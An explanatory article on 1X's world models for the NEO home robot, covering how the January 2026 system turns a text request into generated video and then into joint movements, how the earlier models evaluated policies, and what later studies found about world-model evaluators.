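# The 1X World Model and the NEO home robot

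## What did 1X announce, and what does a reader need to know first?

On 12 January 2026, the company 1X announced the 1X World Model, a control system for NEO, the two-legged humanoid robot it builds for private homes. A user speaks or types a request. The system takes the robot's current camera image and generates a few seconds of video in which NEO does the task. It then works out which movements would produce that video, and the robot carries them out.

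In its press release, 1X (2026) said that NEO could now turn any request into a skill on demand, even with objects and surroundings new to the robot. Daniel Ho, an AI researcher at 1X, said that users could "turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". The accompanying film showed NEO packing a lunch box, opening a sliding door, operating a toilet seat, ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair. According to 1X, the lunch box task involved unfamiliar objects, and the robot's dataset held no examples of the other four tasks.

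AI models for humanoid robots had so far depended on data collected by human operators, but 1X said that NEO could now collect its own data and use it to master new abilities. Bernt Børnich, the founder and chief executive, called this the "starting point" of NEO's ability to teach itself nearly anything an owner might ask for. 1X also expected NEO to improve whenever video-generating AI improved, because the system is built around a video model.

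The Robot Report's trade-press article *1X launches world model enabling NEO robot to learn tasks* (2026) attributes these claims to the company. Its headline ends with the words "by watching videos", which refers to learning that happened during training. When a user asks NEO to iron, the system makes a new video of NEO in the room where the robot is standing, rather than looking up a clip of somebody ironing.

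1X (2026) gave much more detail in a technical post the same day, including the amounts of training data and the success rates on eight tasks. Those tasks include the sliding door and the ironing but not the lunch box, the toilet seat or the hair-brushing. 1X started from a video model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and trained it further on human video, but did not name the model or identify the video collections. It also did not say how many attempts the clips in the film took, or give a date when customers' robots would begin to run the system.

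1X began as Halodi Robotics, which Børnich and three co-founders started in Moss, Norway, in May 2014, according to Contrary Research, a publisher of company profiles. It took its present name in 2023. Børnich explained the name in 1X's *Announcing rebranding* (2023), saying that his EVE androids worked at "1x speed", whereas others had to slow down to work at all. EVE is a wheeled humanoid that 1X was then deploying in the United States. It matters here mainly as a source of data. Monas and Jang (2024) reported in *1X World Model* that the company had gathered thousands of hours of recordings from EVE robots in homes and offices over the previous year. NEO, the company's home robot, has been on pre-order since October 2025 at $20,000 for early buyers. 1X moved its headquarters from Norway to Palo Alto, California, in the summer of 2025 and plans to move again, to San Carlos, also in California,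 according to Humanoid Guide's *1X opens California factory, aims for 10,000 Neo humanoid units*.

### Policies and the cost of demonstrations

Suppose somebody asks NEO to "put the orange in the lunch box". The robot stands at a kitchen counter, with an orange and an open lunch box in view of its cameras.

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns such a situation into motion. It takes in what the robot senses and what somebody has asked for, and outputs the robot's next movements, typically as target positions for the joints. The hands alone need many targets, since the newer ones described in 1X's *NEO's Hands* have 25 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. To get the orange into the box, the policy has to output a long run of these targets, several every second, and small errors matter. If the fingers close a moment too early, they will knock the orange off the counter.

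Engineers do not write these numbers by hand. The common method is imitation. A person performs the task through the robot, the robot records its camera images together with its joint movements, and the policy trains on the recordings until it outputs similar movements in similar situations. Control of the robot by a person at a distance is teleoperation. The operator usually wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arms by moving his or her own. 1X has had staff for this for years: 1X's *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior*, which dates from 2023, lists behaviours that its Android Operations team had taught the robots on their own. (1X also uses teleoperation for a separate purpose, which is to do chores in customers' homes that NEO cannot do alone.)

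Demonstrations of this kind are expensive because they must be recorded in real time. Each hour of data takes an hour on a robot with a trained operator, plus the time to put objects back between attempts. A policy trained in one kitchen may fail in another, so the operators also need many counters, boxes and kinds of fruit. 1X put the requirement at tens of thousands of hours for tasks that a person would find simple. Ten people working full time can record about twenty thousand hours in a year.

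Video of people handling fruit, by contrast, already exists in enormous quantities, but it lacks the joint movements that a teleoperated recording includes. A clip of a hand lifting an orange shows a policy what should happen, but not the motor commands that would make a robot do it. The January 2026 model is an attempt to get around that gap, so that most of the learning can use footage collected without a robot. When 1X (2026) set up a research group called the 1X World Model Lab in June 2026, it still listed recordings from remotely operated robots among the data sources it wanted, alongside web video, first-person human video and simulation.

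### Vision-language-action models

The main rival design, the vision-language-action model (VLA), uses a different source of easily obtained data. Engineers start with a vision-language model, a network that has trained on vast numbers of images and texts and can, for instance, answer questions about a photograph. They add a component that outputs movements, then train the result on robot demonstrations. Physical Intelligence's π0.6, Figure's Helix and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 are all VLAs.

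At the counter, a VLA can use its earlier training to tell the orange from an apple and the lunch box from a toaster, but it has to learn how to reach, grip and let go from the robot data. 1X argued that this is a flaw in the design, because training on images and text rewards a model for recognising and describing things more than for predicting how they behave when pushed. The model therefore has to learn physics from the robot data, which is expensive. The company also argued that a model trained on video has already had to predict how an orange rolls.

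### World models and video generation

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, and Monas and Jang had in mind one that predicts how it will change in response to an agent's behaviour. Given the view of the counter and the movement "close the right hand and raise it", such a model should predict that the orange will rise with the hand. If the hand starts a few inches to the left, it should predict that the orange will stay where it is. 1X's own systems produce video, but a prediction can take other forms. Mereu, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative World Modelling for Humanoids*, a report on their entry to a public contest that 1X ran, allow for models that predict "compact latent states", which are compressed numerical summaries of a scene.

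The January 2026 model takes an instruction as input, whereas Monas and Jang's takes a movement. To do this, it uses a text-to-video diffusion model. During training, the software adds random noise to the frames of a real, captioned clip and has the network estimate the noise. It then adjusts the network to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge number of clips, with noise ranging from a faint speckle to so heavy that almost nothing of the original remains. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time and using the text to guide the result towards a clip that matches it. If the software also supplies a first frame, the clip continues from that frame.

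Because the process begins with random noise, the same photograph of the counter and the same request can produce different videos on different runs. NEO might lift the orange from above in one, scoop it from the side in another, and pick up the lunch box by mistake in a third. Generation is also slow by the standards of robot control, because every video takes many passes through a large network.

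General-purpose video generators need further training before they can be used to control NEO. 1X gave Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora as examples of models whose clips look strikingly real but fall short of what control requires. Given the orange task, such a model might show the scene from across the kitchen instead of from NEO's own cameras, bend the arm in a way that NEO's joints do not allow, or have the orange vanish from the counter and reappear in the box. So 1X trained its video model further, on first-person footage of people and then on footage of NEO. 1X also argues that a human-shaped robot helps, because if NEO's body moves and yields much as a person's does, a motion that looks right in human video is more likely to work on the robot.

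### From video back to movement

Even a perfect video of NEO packing the orange doesn't specify how the robot's motors should move. An inverse dynamics model, or IDM, infers those movements from the video. It is called inverse because a forward model in robotics starts with a situation and a movement and predicts the resulting situation, while an inverse model takes an earlier and a later frame and infers the movements that lead from one to the other. If NEO's open hand is above the orange in one frame and closed around it in the next, the IDM outputs the joint movements that lower the hand and close the fingers. Applying the IDM along the whole generated video produces a complete sequence of movements for the robot to execute.

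An IDM does much less than a policy. It only has to model how NEO's body looks when its joints move, not what a lunch box is or what the user wants, so it can train on recordings in which the robot does nothing useful. But it is limited by working only from images, where fingers resting on an orange can look nearly identical to fingers squeezing it.

In open-loop control, a robot executes a fixed plan to the end without checking the result, while in closed-loop control it keeps taking new observations and corrects its movements. If somebody nudges the lunch box while NEO's arm is in the air, an open-loop system drops the orange where the box used to be, but a closed-loop system can follow the box. As 1X described it, the January 2026 model generates five seconds of video, extracts the movements and executes them. The company listed as future work closed-loop replanning, which would let the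 system revise its plan in the middle of a longer task.

### Three systems with one name

1X has used the name "World Model" for three different systems. The first two, from September 2024 and June 2025, predict the results of given movements. A separate program, called a policy, proposes how to move the robot's arm, and the world model predicts the outcome, such as whether an orange will end up in a box. This lets 1X test a policy without running it on a robot every time. The third system, from January 2026, chooses the movements itself.

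To state the difference exactly, let *o* be the robot's current view, *ℓ* the instruction, *a* the movements and *o′* the later views.

- A policy of any kind, a VLA included, maps (*o*, *ℓ*) to *a*.
- The 2024 and 2025 models map (*o*, *a*) to *o′*.
- The January 2026 model maps (*o*, *ℓ*) to *o′* with its video generator, and then (*o*, *o′*) to *a* with its IDM.

Taken end to end, the January 2026 model therefore has the inputs and outputs of a policy. It is a video-based policy, which predicts a video and derives movements from it, so its natural competitors are VLAs. The two earlier models are closer to simulators.

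The 1X world model changed sharply between June 2025 and January 2026, although its name stayed the same. In June 2025, 1X distinguished its world model from text-to-video systems by arguing that a simulator for robots must respond to exact trajectories, and that an instruction like "Grab the mug" is too loose (1X, 2025). Seven months later, the company announced a world model that takes such instructions. The two positions are compatible because the models have different uses. Someone testing a policy already has the movements and wants to know the outcome, whereas someone who wants an orange packed in a lunch box knows the outcome and needs the movements. Good results from the 2025 model in evaluating policies are therefore no evidence that the January 2026 model can pack a lunch. General coverage of the field tends to treat the two jobs as one. CNA's *How AI ‘world models’ are helping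 robots learn to adapt* (2026), for example, describes a single technology that lets machines anticipate how conditions could change and decide how to respond.

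## What were 1X's earlier world models for?

1X built its 2024 and 2025 world models to test policies. Each time a robotics company trains a new version of its policy, it has to find out whether that version does housework better than the old one. Testing this on real robots is slow, and the results go out of date.

### Why a home robot is hard to test

Retraining NEO's policy to make the robot better at packing oranges may also make it worse at opening doors. 1X argued in 2024 that if a robot can do 1,000 tasks, it is very hard to know whether a new policy has improved on all of them. Testing even one task takes many attempts. If the robot succeeds half the time, 100 attempts leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. 1X later estimated that judging a single checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, takes hundreds to thousands of attempts. One training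 run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and a full evaluation across varied homes takes days to weeks.

The surroundings also change. 1X published a chart of a shirt-folding policy whose performance fell over 50 days even though the policy itself stayed the same. It attributed such declines to subtle changes in the background and lighting. These changes make it hard to compare policies tested at different times. If one policy folds 80% of shirts in March and another folds 70% in May, the difference may be due to the room, and nobody can recreate the March conditions to check.

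1X found fault with each of the cheaper ways to test a policy. Engineers can measure how closely a policy's movements match a human operator's without using a robot, but 1X calls this an unreliable guide to real performance. One reason is that a one-centimetre error is harmless while the hand is in mid-air but can ruin a grasp. Physics simulators such as MuJoCo and Isaac Sim compute motion from equations and can repeat a test exactly, but they work best with rigid objects, and somebody has to model each object by hand. 1X asked how anyone would simulate a robot opening a cardboard box of coffee filters or unscrewing a frozen jar. Other researchers have automated tests on real robots. One such system, AutoEval, runs about 850 attempts a day, but it handles only fixed table-top scenes and has to stop periodically to let the motors cool.

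1X had a commercial reason to care about this. Language model developers can predict roughly how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, and these "scaling laws" help justify the enormous sums they spend. Robotics has no scaling laws as dependable. In slides for a 2025 contest, 1X argued that larger models and datasets do not always produce better robots, and that nobody can establish scaling laws without consistent evaluation.

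### The 2024 model

1X trained its 2024 world model as a simulator, using data recorded by its EVE robots, so nobody had to model objects like curtains or T-shirts by hand.

1X started the model from the same frames with different robot movements to show that it responded to them. One set of movements took EVE through a left-hand door, another took it through a right-hand door, and a third had it play air guitar. In a scene with several boxes, the boxes the gripper grasped rose with it and the others stayed put. The model also generated a complete shirt-folding sequence, which is hard for conventional simulators because cloth bends.

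The model also made serious mistakes. Objects changed shape or colour while the robot handled them, and some vanished. In one video a spoon correctly fell to the table when the gripper let go, but in another a plate hung in the air. When 1X placed EVE in front of a mirror, the model failed to generate a reflection that copied the robot's movements.

The plate error matters more than the mirror error because, if dropped plates hang in the air, a policy that drops plates may look as good as one that puts them down. The 2024 simulator was a promising idea, and 1X was open about its faults. But 1X illustrated the model with selected clips, gave no figure for how often its predictions matched a real robot, and did not use it to compare two policies.

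### The 1X World Model Challenge

Along with the 2024 model, 1X announced a public contest with three planned stages: compression, sampling and evaluation. It released more than 100 hours of encoded robot video with some baseline models, and offered $10,000 to the first entrant to reach a set score in compression. For the sampling stage, 1X added 100 hours of raw video with matching records of the robot's state. It also gave its video to NVIDIA's world-model team, which encoded it with Cosmos, NVIDIA's software for turning video into compact codes. That version became public too.

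In the compression track, an entry receives codes for 17 frames of video, plus the robot's past and future states, and has to predict the codes for the next 17 frames. The score is a cross-entropy, which is lower when the entry gives more probability to the codes that actually occur. In the sampling track, an entry sees 17 frames and has to produce the image that the robot's camera will record two seconds later. The score there is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

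PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the average squared difference between predicted and real pixel values. A higher score is better. At 23 decibels, the typical pixel error is about 7% of the full brightness range.

OpenDriveLab organised the contest's 2025 rounds around two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. It offered $3,000 to the champion of each round and a further $5,000 for innovation at ICCV. A team named Duke won the CVPR round. Revontuli, whose members came mostly from universities in Finland and Scotland, came first in both tracks at ICCV and won both awards.

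| Track | What an entry predicts | Measure | Revontuli | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The camera image two seconds ahead | PSNR, higher is better | 23.00 dB | 21.56 dB |
| Compression | Codes for the next 17 frames | Cross-entropy, lower is better | 6.64 | 7.50 |

For the sampling track, Mereu and colleagues adapted Wan 2.2, an openly available video generator with five billion parameters. Wan normally generates video from one image and a text prompt. The team changed it to continue from several frames, left the prompt blank, and used the robot's state, 25 numbers per frame, to adjust the network's internal layers. They trained only a small set of added parameters. With 32 high-end GPUs, they reached first place in 36 hours, whereas the runner-up needed about a month. For the compression track, they trained a smaller network from scratch on about 306,000 samples in under 17 hours.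 The sampling result supports an assumption behind 1X's later systems that a general video generator already contains much of what a robot simulator needs.

The team also exposed a weakness in the scoring. PSNR gives a lower score to a sharp image with an arm slightly out of place than to a blurred image that blends several possible positions. So Mereu and colleagues generated 20 predictions and averaged them. In one comparison this raised the test score from 21.05 to 22.42 decibels, while a standard measure of realism got much worse on their validation data. Most of the blur was in fast-moving parts of the picture, such as the robot's arms, which somebody judging a grasp needs to see. The team acknowledged that the best way to generate predictions for decision-making was still an open question.

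In the contest's third stage, entrants were supposed to use a world model to rank policies without running them on a robot, which 1X called its "holy grail". But the 2025 leaderboards had columns only for compression and sampling. The contest therefore showed who could predict robot video best, but did not establish whether better predictions lead to better choices between policies.

### The 2025 model

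1X took up that question itself in June 2025. In *Evaluating Bits, not Atoms*, its technical report on the 2025 model, 1X described a system that outputs a judgement as well as a video. The system works on clips of four seconds:

1. One encoder compresses the first frames of the clip, and another compresses the movements that a policy proposes.
2. A central network combines the two and predicts a compressed version of the whole clip.
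3. One decoder turns the prediction into video frames.
4. Another decoder turns it into a state value, a number that indicates how well the task is going.

The compressed format let 1X train the model on data from both the wheeled EVE and the walking NEO, even though the two robots take different commands. 1X first trained the model on web video, then on recordings from its own robots, some made while a human operator controlled the robot and some while it acted by itself.

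To teach the model to judge, 1X labelled the last frame of each attempt +1 if the robot succeeded and −1 if it failed. Earlier frames got smaller values through discounting. In the usual form of this method, the value at frame *t* is

*v*(*t*) = γ^(*T* − *t*) · *y*

where *T* is the last frame, *y* is +1 or −1, and γ is a number slightly below 1. 1X does not state its γ. At 0.99, a frame 100 steps before a success would get a value of 0.37, and a frame 100 steps before a failure would get −0.37. Frames near the end thus carry a strong verdict, and early frames, when the attempt could still go either way, carry a weak one. Because the model outputs this number itself, no person has to watch thousands of generated videos and mark them.

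One of 1X's demonstrations compared a generated video with a real one. In the real scene NEO reached for a mug, but the model had no information that a mug was there, so it generated a gripper that followed the commanded path and closed on empty space. The arm's motion was still correct, and a simulator needs to follow commands in this way. If the model invented a mug because grippers usually close on something, it would make policies look more successful than they are.

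### What the experiments found

1X measured the 2025 model by its success-prediction accuracy, the share of attempts for which it correctly foretold success or failure. Guessing would score 50%. There were three tasks:

- **Airfryer:** NEO pulls the tray out of an air fryer, picks up an object from a cutting board, drops it in the tray and pushes the tray back. One mistake anywhere counts as a failure.
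- **Arcade:** EVE grasps an object and drops it through an opening at the top of a station.
- **Shelf:** EVE moves an object from one quarter of a shelf to another, as instructed in words, and must leave it standing upright.

For Airfryer and Arcade, 1X trained versions of the model on between 10% and 100% of the available data, with equal numbers of successes and failures. Accuracy improved on both tasks as the amount of data increased. In the Airfryer videos, the model trained on little data treated the tray and the body of the fryer as one object, so pulling the handle dragged the whole appliance off the counter. With more data, the tray slid out properly.

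The Shelf experiment tested whether practice on one task helps with another. Trained on Shelf data alone, the model scored 63.06%. When 1X added the Arcade data, which was nearly seven times as large, the score rose to 71.17%. 1X took this as evidence that grasping and collisions work similarly across tasks, and that accuracy will keep growing as it collects data from more tasks. However, 1X does not say how many attempts the test contained. The smallest test that could produce both percentages has 111 attempts, which would make the gain nine more correct predictions. With so few attempts, luck could explain a good part of the improvement, though the real test may have been larger.

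1X also compared sources of data and found that recordings of policies acting autonomously helped most, especially recordings of failures. Without them, the model predicted success too often. In its videos, objects shifted into positions where the robot could grasp them more easily, the gripper caught things that were out of reach, and obstacles did not block the robot. Asking human operators to fail on purpose did not solve this, because their failures were too obvious. Policies tend to fail narrowly, and an evaluator has to recognise those near misses. 1X gave no figures for this comparison, but the finding is plausible and later work by others supports it.

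### Choosing between policies

To find out whether the model could pick the better policy, 1X compared its forecasts with tests on a real robot. In each experiment an operator ran policies in random order on one robot in one place. The tests were double-blind, and 1X added up the results afterwards. On Arcade, each run lasted ten minutes, and somebody reset the scene if the robot failed three grasps in a row or got stuck. The score was

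(successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts

1X explains the last term as a reward for trying more often, but as printed it is always 0.3, because it divides 0.3 × attempts by attempts. The score is therefore the success rate, minus a penalty for resets, plus a constant. The constant does not change which policy ranks higher, but a fast policy gets less credit than 1X intended.

1X used the 2025 model to decide some design questions. The model predicted that a policy would do better if it received the positions of the robot's joints as well as its camera images, and real tests confirmed this. It also correctly predicted that the larger of two image-processing networks would do better. When 1X compared individual checkpoints, a much higher predicted score usually meant a higher real score, though the predicted and real gaps could differ in size.

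These results are encouraging but limited. 1X presents them as charts and reports no correlation coefficient. In the test of joint positions, 1X says it ran the checkpoints that the model rated most and least promising, and agreement is easier to see at the extremes than in the middle. All the published comparisons come from Arcade, a task for EVE. 1X showed that the model could predict NEO's success with an air fryer, but not that it could rank NEO's policies.

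1X listed two main weaknesses in its 2025 model. The model struggled with objects missing from its training data, such as a particular plant, and small errors in the position of the robot's lower body added up as it walked. The first weakness undermines one of the most attractive uses of the system, which is to save a scene where a robot failed in a customer's home and check whether the next policy would succeed in it. 1X's hypothetical example was a robot failing to make coffee with an unfamiliar machine, which is the sort of object the model simulated badly.

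### Is 70% accuracy enough?

1X claimed that if one policy truly succeeds 15 percentage points more often than another, a world model with 70% accuracy can still identify the better policy 90% of the time. This can be true because the average of many unreliable judgements is fairly reliable. The number of judgements needed depends on assumptions that 1X does not state, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

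Assume that the model is right about 70% of successes and 70% of failures, and that its errors are independent of each other and of the policy. A policy with a true success rate *p* will then appear to succeed at the rate

*q* = 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

The first term covers successes that the model predicts correctly, and the second covers failures that it predicts as successes. Two policies that succeed 60% and 45% of the time will appear to succeed 54% and 48% of the time, so the 15-point gap between them shrinks to 6 points.

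To rank two policies 6 points apart correctly 90% of the time, the model needs about 230 trials of each. With *n* trials per policy, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(0.498/*n*), and the gap has to be 1.28 times that. The ranking would be correct about 73% of the time with 50 trials per policy and more than 99% of the time with 1,000. A perfect evaluator would need about 36 trials per policy to reach 90%. On these assumptions, the model's errors multiply the required number of trials by about six, so using it saves a lot of money if a simulated trial costs far less than a sixth as much as a real one.

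1X gave two further reasons for confidence. It often saw the same gap across many checkpoints, and it could start both policies from identical scenes. Both help against random error, but neither helps if the model is biased towards one of the policies, and the assumption that it is unbiased is the one most likely to fail. Suppose that the weaker policy tends to close its gripper slightly too early, and that the model misses this and wrongly predicts success for 45% of the policy's failures instead of 30%. The weaker policy will then appear to succeed 56% of the time, against 54% for the better one, and more trials will only make this wrong result look more certain. 1X itself reported errors of this kind, such as misjudged grasps and ignored obstacles, so the 90% figure is best read as what the method could do with an unbiased model.

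### How well do world models judge policies in 2026?

Other groups have since tested the idea on more policies and published figures. Several compared their models' results with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on trials with real robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results over eight policies, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The whole simulated evaluation took the equivalent of 100 hours on a single H100 GPU. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six policies for a model trained on failures as well as successes. Runway's *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* reports 0.95 for the company's own model, with people grading the generated videos.

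Each of these high figures averages a policy's results over many tasks, so an evaluator can overestimate success on one task, underestimate it on another, and still get the average right. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, both in a conventional simulator and in seven world models, and calculated the correlation between the simulator's results and each model's within each task. The best model averaged 0.597 and the next best only 0.260. Repeating the tests in the original simulator gave 0.942, so chance does not explain the shortfall. The result for each task matters more than the average to a company that wants to know whether a new policy has become worse at opening doors.

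World models have also continued to overestimate how well policies perform. Both of the world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier for policies than they were in reality, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports scores that were slightly too high, though they correlated strongly with real tests. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model showed robots completing tasks after grasps that had failed. Further training aimed at this problem cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. In contrast, *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a version of Wan 2.2 that underestimated the three best of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly. However, those eight had success rates from 29% to 85%, and neighbouring checkpoints from one training run usually differ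 much less.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of what makes a good evaluator. The group gathered 324,000 segments of generated video from contest entries by more than 100 teams and joined them into complete attempts at a task. People scored each attempt, mainly on whether it ended in the same success or failure as the real one. The group then compared these scores with automatic measures of video quality. Videos that scored well on whether objects keep their identity and perspective tended to have correct outcomes. Videos with steadier backgrounds tended to have less accurate outcomes, because a model that leaves out the robot's movements and generates a still picture scores very well for steadiness.

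Ma and colleagues also found that the quality of a model's short videos is a poor guide to the quality of its long ones, because each generated segment is the starting point for the next and errors build up. Over 40 seconds, the PSNR of Wan 2.2, the generator Revontuli had adapted, fell from about 14 decibels to 10. Giving a related model a memory of the first frame and of earlier events helped considerably. By comparison, entrants in 1X's contest had to predict an image two seconds ahead, and 1X's 2025 model worked with four-second clips.

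The group used these lessons to build an evaluator, also called GigaWorld-1, trained on about 13,000 hours of video. Its headline improvement of 14.9% over Wan 2.2 is in the average of six measures of video quality. In the more relevant test, the group ran policies inside the model on four tasks, including folding a paper box and pouring out fries. GigaWorld-1's estimates were closer to the real success rates than those of the contest entries, which were often too high, but the results appear only in charts, without a correlation. The group still lists overly optimistic predictions about failures that depend on contact as a problem to solve.

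A world model saves money partly by generating video faster, in fewer denoising steps, but using too few can make it rank policies incorrectly. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some models reversed the real ranking of two well-known policies when they used only two steps.

World models are even worse at showing why a policy fails, which engineers need to know to fix it. On one block-sorting task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, a policy failed mostly while grasping a small block, in 66% of attempts. One world model put that figure at 6% and predicted that the policy would fail mostly while placing a block, so an engineer who trusted it would work on the wrong skill. The models also missed sudden losses of reliability. Turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to zero, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement.

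Zhang and colleagues' study is particularly relevant to 1X because it included a real humanoid, the G1. They tested four versions of a policy on sweeping up trash and four on collecting clothes. The world model that best tracked differences in the versions' kinds of failure on sweeping had a correlation of 0.51 on that task, but −0.21 on collecting clothes. Four versions per task are too few for precise figures, but an evaluator that works on one task may not work on another, and 1X has published policy comparisons only for the Arcade task.

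## How does a prompt become a movement?

After each request, NEO cannot start moving until the January 2026 model has finished computing. According to 1X's technical post *From Video to Action* (2026), the system takes 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video and one more second to extract the movements. Somebody who asks NEO to put the orange in the lunch box therefore waits about 12 seconds for five seconds of movement.

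### One request from start to finish

1X's software sends the request as text to an inference server, a computer that runs trained models on demand. The server also receives a starting frame from NEO's camera. The video model then generates a clip, running on several graphics processors at once in a set-up that 1X built with the cloud company Verda. The IDM extracts the movements from the clip, and NEO executes them.

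The robot finishes its plan after five seconds, whether or not the orange is in the box. To do anything more, it needs a new picture and a new video. This two-stage scheme, which generates the video first and then works out the movements, follows the earlier research systems UniPi and DreamGen.

The wording of a request may matter more than a user would expect. 1X trained the video model on long, descriptive captions because the model follows them better than brief labels, but a user's request may be as short as "put the orange in the lunch box." 1X does not say whether its software expands short requests into fuller descriptions before generating the video.

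### How the video model fills in five seconds

Five seconds of video at modest resolution contain around a hundred million colour values. Generating them directly would take too much computation, so video generators usually work on a compressed version. *EVA* (2026) describes a robot planner that does this. An encoder compresses the training clips, the generator works entirely in the compressed form, and a decoder expands its output into frames.

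The starting picture and the request both steer this process. In a common design, the software compresses the picture too and supplies it to the network at every step, which keeps the generated frames consistent with this particular counter and with the position of NEO's arm. A separate network turns the request into lists of numbers that the video network uses at every step. Many generators also strengthen the influence of the text by running the network twice per step, once with the text and once without, and exaggerating the difference:

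*u* = *u*(no text) + *g* · (*u*(text) − *u*(no text))

Here *u* is the change the software makes to the noisy clip, and *g* is a number above 1. A larger *g* gives videos that match the request more closely but vary less. Running the network twice roughly doubles the computation. 1X has not said whether its model uses this technique.

Most generators of this kind also refine all the frames of a clip together. This helps keep the clip consistent, because the frames where the orange lies in the box influence the frames where the hand is carrying it. But it also means that the first second of video is ready only when the last is, so NEO cannot begin to reach while the server is still generating the end of the clip. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) names diffusion and a close relative, flow matching, as the methods the best video models generally use.

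### Why ordinary generated video cannot drive a robot

1X says general-purpose generators make errors in viewpoint and depth, feasible joint motion, and physics. Each kind of error makes the robot fail in a different way.

Depth is difficult because a single picture does not determine it. In a simple camera, a point that lies a distance *X* to the side and *Z* in front appears at the position

*x* = *f* · *X* / *Z*

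where *f* depends on the lens. An orange 7 centimetres wide at a distance of 50 centimetres looks exactly as wide as one of 7.7 centimetres at 55. If the video model takes the orange for the larger and more distant one, it may generate a hand that closes five centimetres too far away. The video will look right and the robot will miss. The lens matters as well: if the generated clip drifts towards the look of a phone camera, *f* changes, and an IDM trained on NEO's cameras will misjudge how far the hand moved.

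Training on NEO's own recordings reduced such errors but did not remove them. 1X reports that the real robot sometimes undershoots or overshoots even when the generated video shows success, and attributes this to pretraining on single-camera video. It suggests adding depth data or a second viewpoint.

Infeasible motion causes a different problem. A generated arm might cross the counter faster than NEO's motors can turn, or bend where NEO has no joint. The IDM still outputs movements for these frames, although its training data contained no frames like them. *EVA* compares the commands that an IDM extracted from clean clips with those from clips with visual faults. The commands from clean clips changed smoothly, while those from faulty clips fluctuated, especially for the gripper and the joint nearest to it, which are the parts that most need to be accurate when a robot picks up an orange.

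Physics errors in the video can pass through the IDM undetected. For example, NEO's fingers might close just beside the orange in the video, but the orange rises with the hand anyway. The arm's motion is feasible, so the IDM extracts it correctly, and the real robot raises its hand without the orange.

In *Dream.exe*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a robot succeeds at a task by following a video model's output. They gave each model a picture of a simulated kitchen and an instruction, extracted the arm's path from the resulting video, and had a simulated robot arm follow it. Across 101 tasks, the best model, ByteDance's SeedDance 2.0, succeeded 16.5% of the time, and Google's Veo 3.1 succeeded 6.9% of the time. Only one general-purpose model completed any tasks with several stages, such as opening a drawer and then taking something out. Most failures came from impossible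 arm motion or from "phantom grasps", in which an object moves although the gripper isn't holding it.

These scores somewhat understate the video models because the extraction method also makes mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to videos of a simulated robot actually doing the tasks, only 60% of the extracted paths worked. With exact depth from the simulator instead of estimated depth, 98% worked. Estimating depth is therefore a serious obstacle even when the video is accurate.

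AI judges' scores for the physical plausibility of the videos had almost no correlation with success (−0.03), and the model they rated most plausible, LTX 2.3, succeeded least often. Human raters predicted success better. The three models whose videos they thought most likely to work were also the three that succeeded most often.

Zhao and colleagues trained Wan 2.2 further on video of the simulated robot. Its clips came to look more like that robot, but its success rate barely moved, from 4.4% to 4.9% at best. A video model can therefore learn what a robot looks like without learning what it can do. 1X, in contrast, says that its further training made a large difference. Both findings can be true, since Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model only lightly and did not use an IDM trained on the robot's own movements.

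### How the IDM works

The IDM compares the frames at positions *t* and *t* + *W* in the generated video, and 1X set *W* to 8. 1X does not state the frame rate, but at 16 frames per second the gap would be half a second. The gap is a compromise, because neighbouring frames may differ too little to measure, while many different movements could connect frames that are far apart.

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the same two-frame design. Its IDM received neither the instruction nor the robot's joint readings, so that it would capture only how the robot moves. An IDM built this way cannot correct a video that shows the wrong task. If the video shows NEO picking up the lunch box instead of the orange, the IDM extracts the movements for picking up the lunch box.

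The first part of 1X's IDM is Depth Anything, a network that other researchers trained to estimate distances from a single picture. It processes both frames, and the IDM uses the network's internal numerical summaries of them. 1X does not explain the choice, but a hand moving straight away from the camera changes the picture very little, and a network that already represents depth is more likely to detect that motion.

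The second part, which 1X calls a flow-matching head, turns these summaries into movements. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, explain the method. Let *x*₁ be a real sequence of movements from the training data and *x*₀ a random sequence of the same length. The training software picks a number *s* between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

*x*ₛ = (1 − *s*) · *x*₀ + *s* · *x*₁

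As *s* goes from 0 to 1, the mixture travels in a straight line from noise to the real movements, at the constant velocity *x*₁ − *x*₀. The network receives the mixture and *s*, and here also the summaries of the two frames, *c*. It has to output that velocity, and training reduces its average squared error:

loss = average of ‖ *u*(*x*ₛ, *s*, *c*) − (*x*₁ − *x*₀) ‖²

To extract movements from a new pair of frames, the software draws fresh noise and follows the network's velocities from *s* = 0 to *s* = 1 in small steps.

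In a simplified example with only one number to predict, NEO's elbow should turn 10 degrees. If the random starting value is −2, the correct velocity is 12. Four steps, each adding a quarter of that velocity, take the value from −2 to 1, 4, 7 and 10. In practice, the network handles many joints and several moments at once, and its velocities are only approximately right.

Two frames are sometimes compatible with more than one movement, for instance when the hand hides the fingers. A simpler network that outputs movements directly and is trained to minimise squared error would then output the average of the possibilities, which may be a movement the robot never makes. Flow matching can instead produce one of the possibilities, depending on the starting noise.

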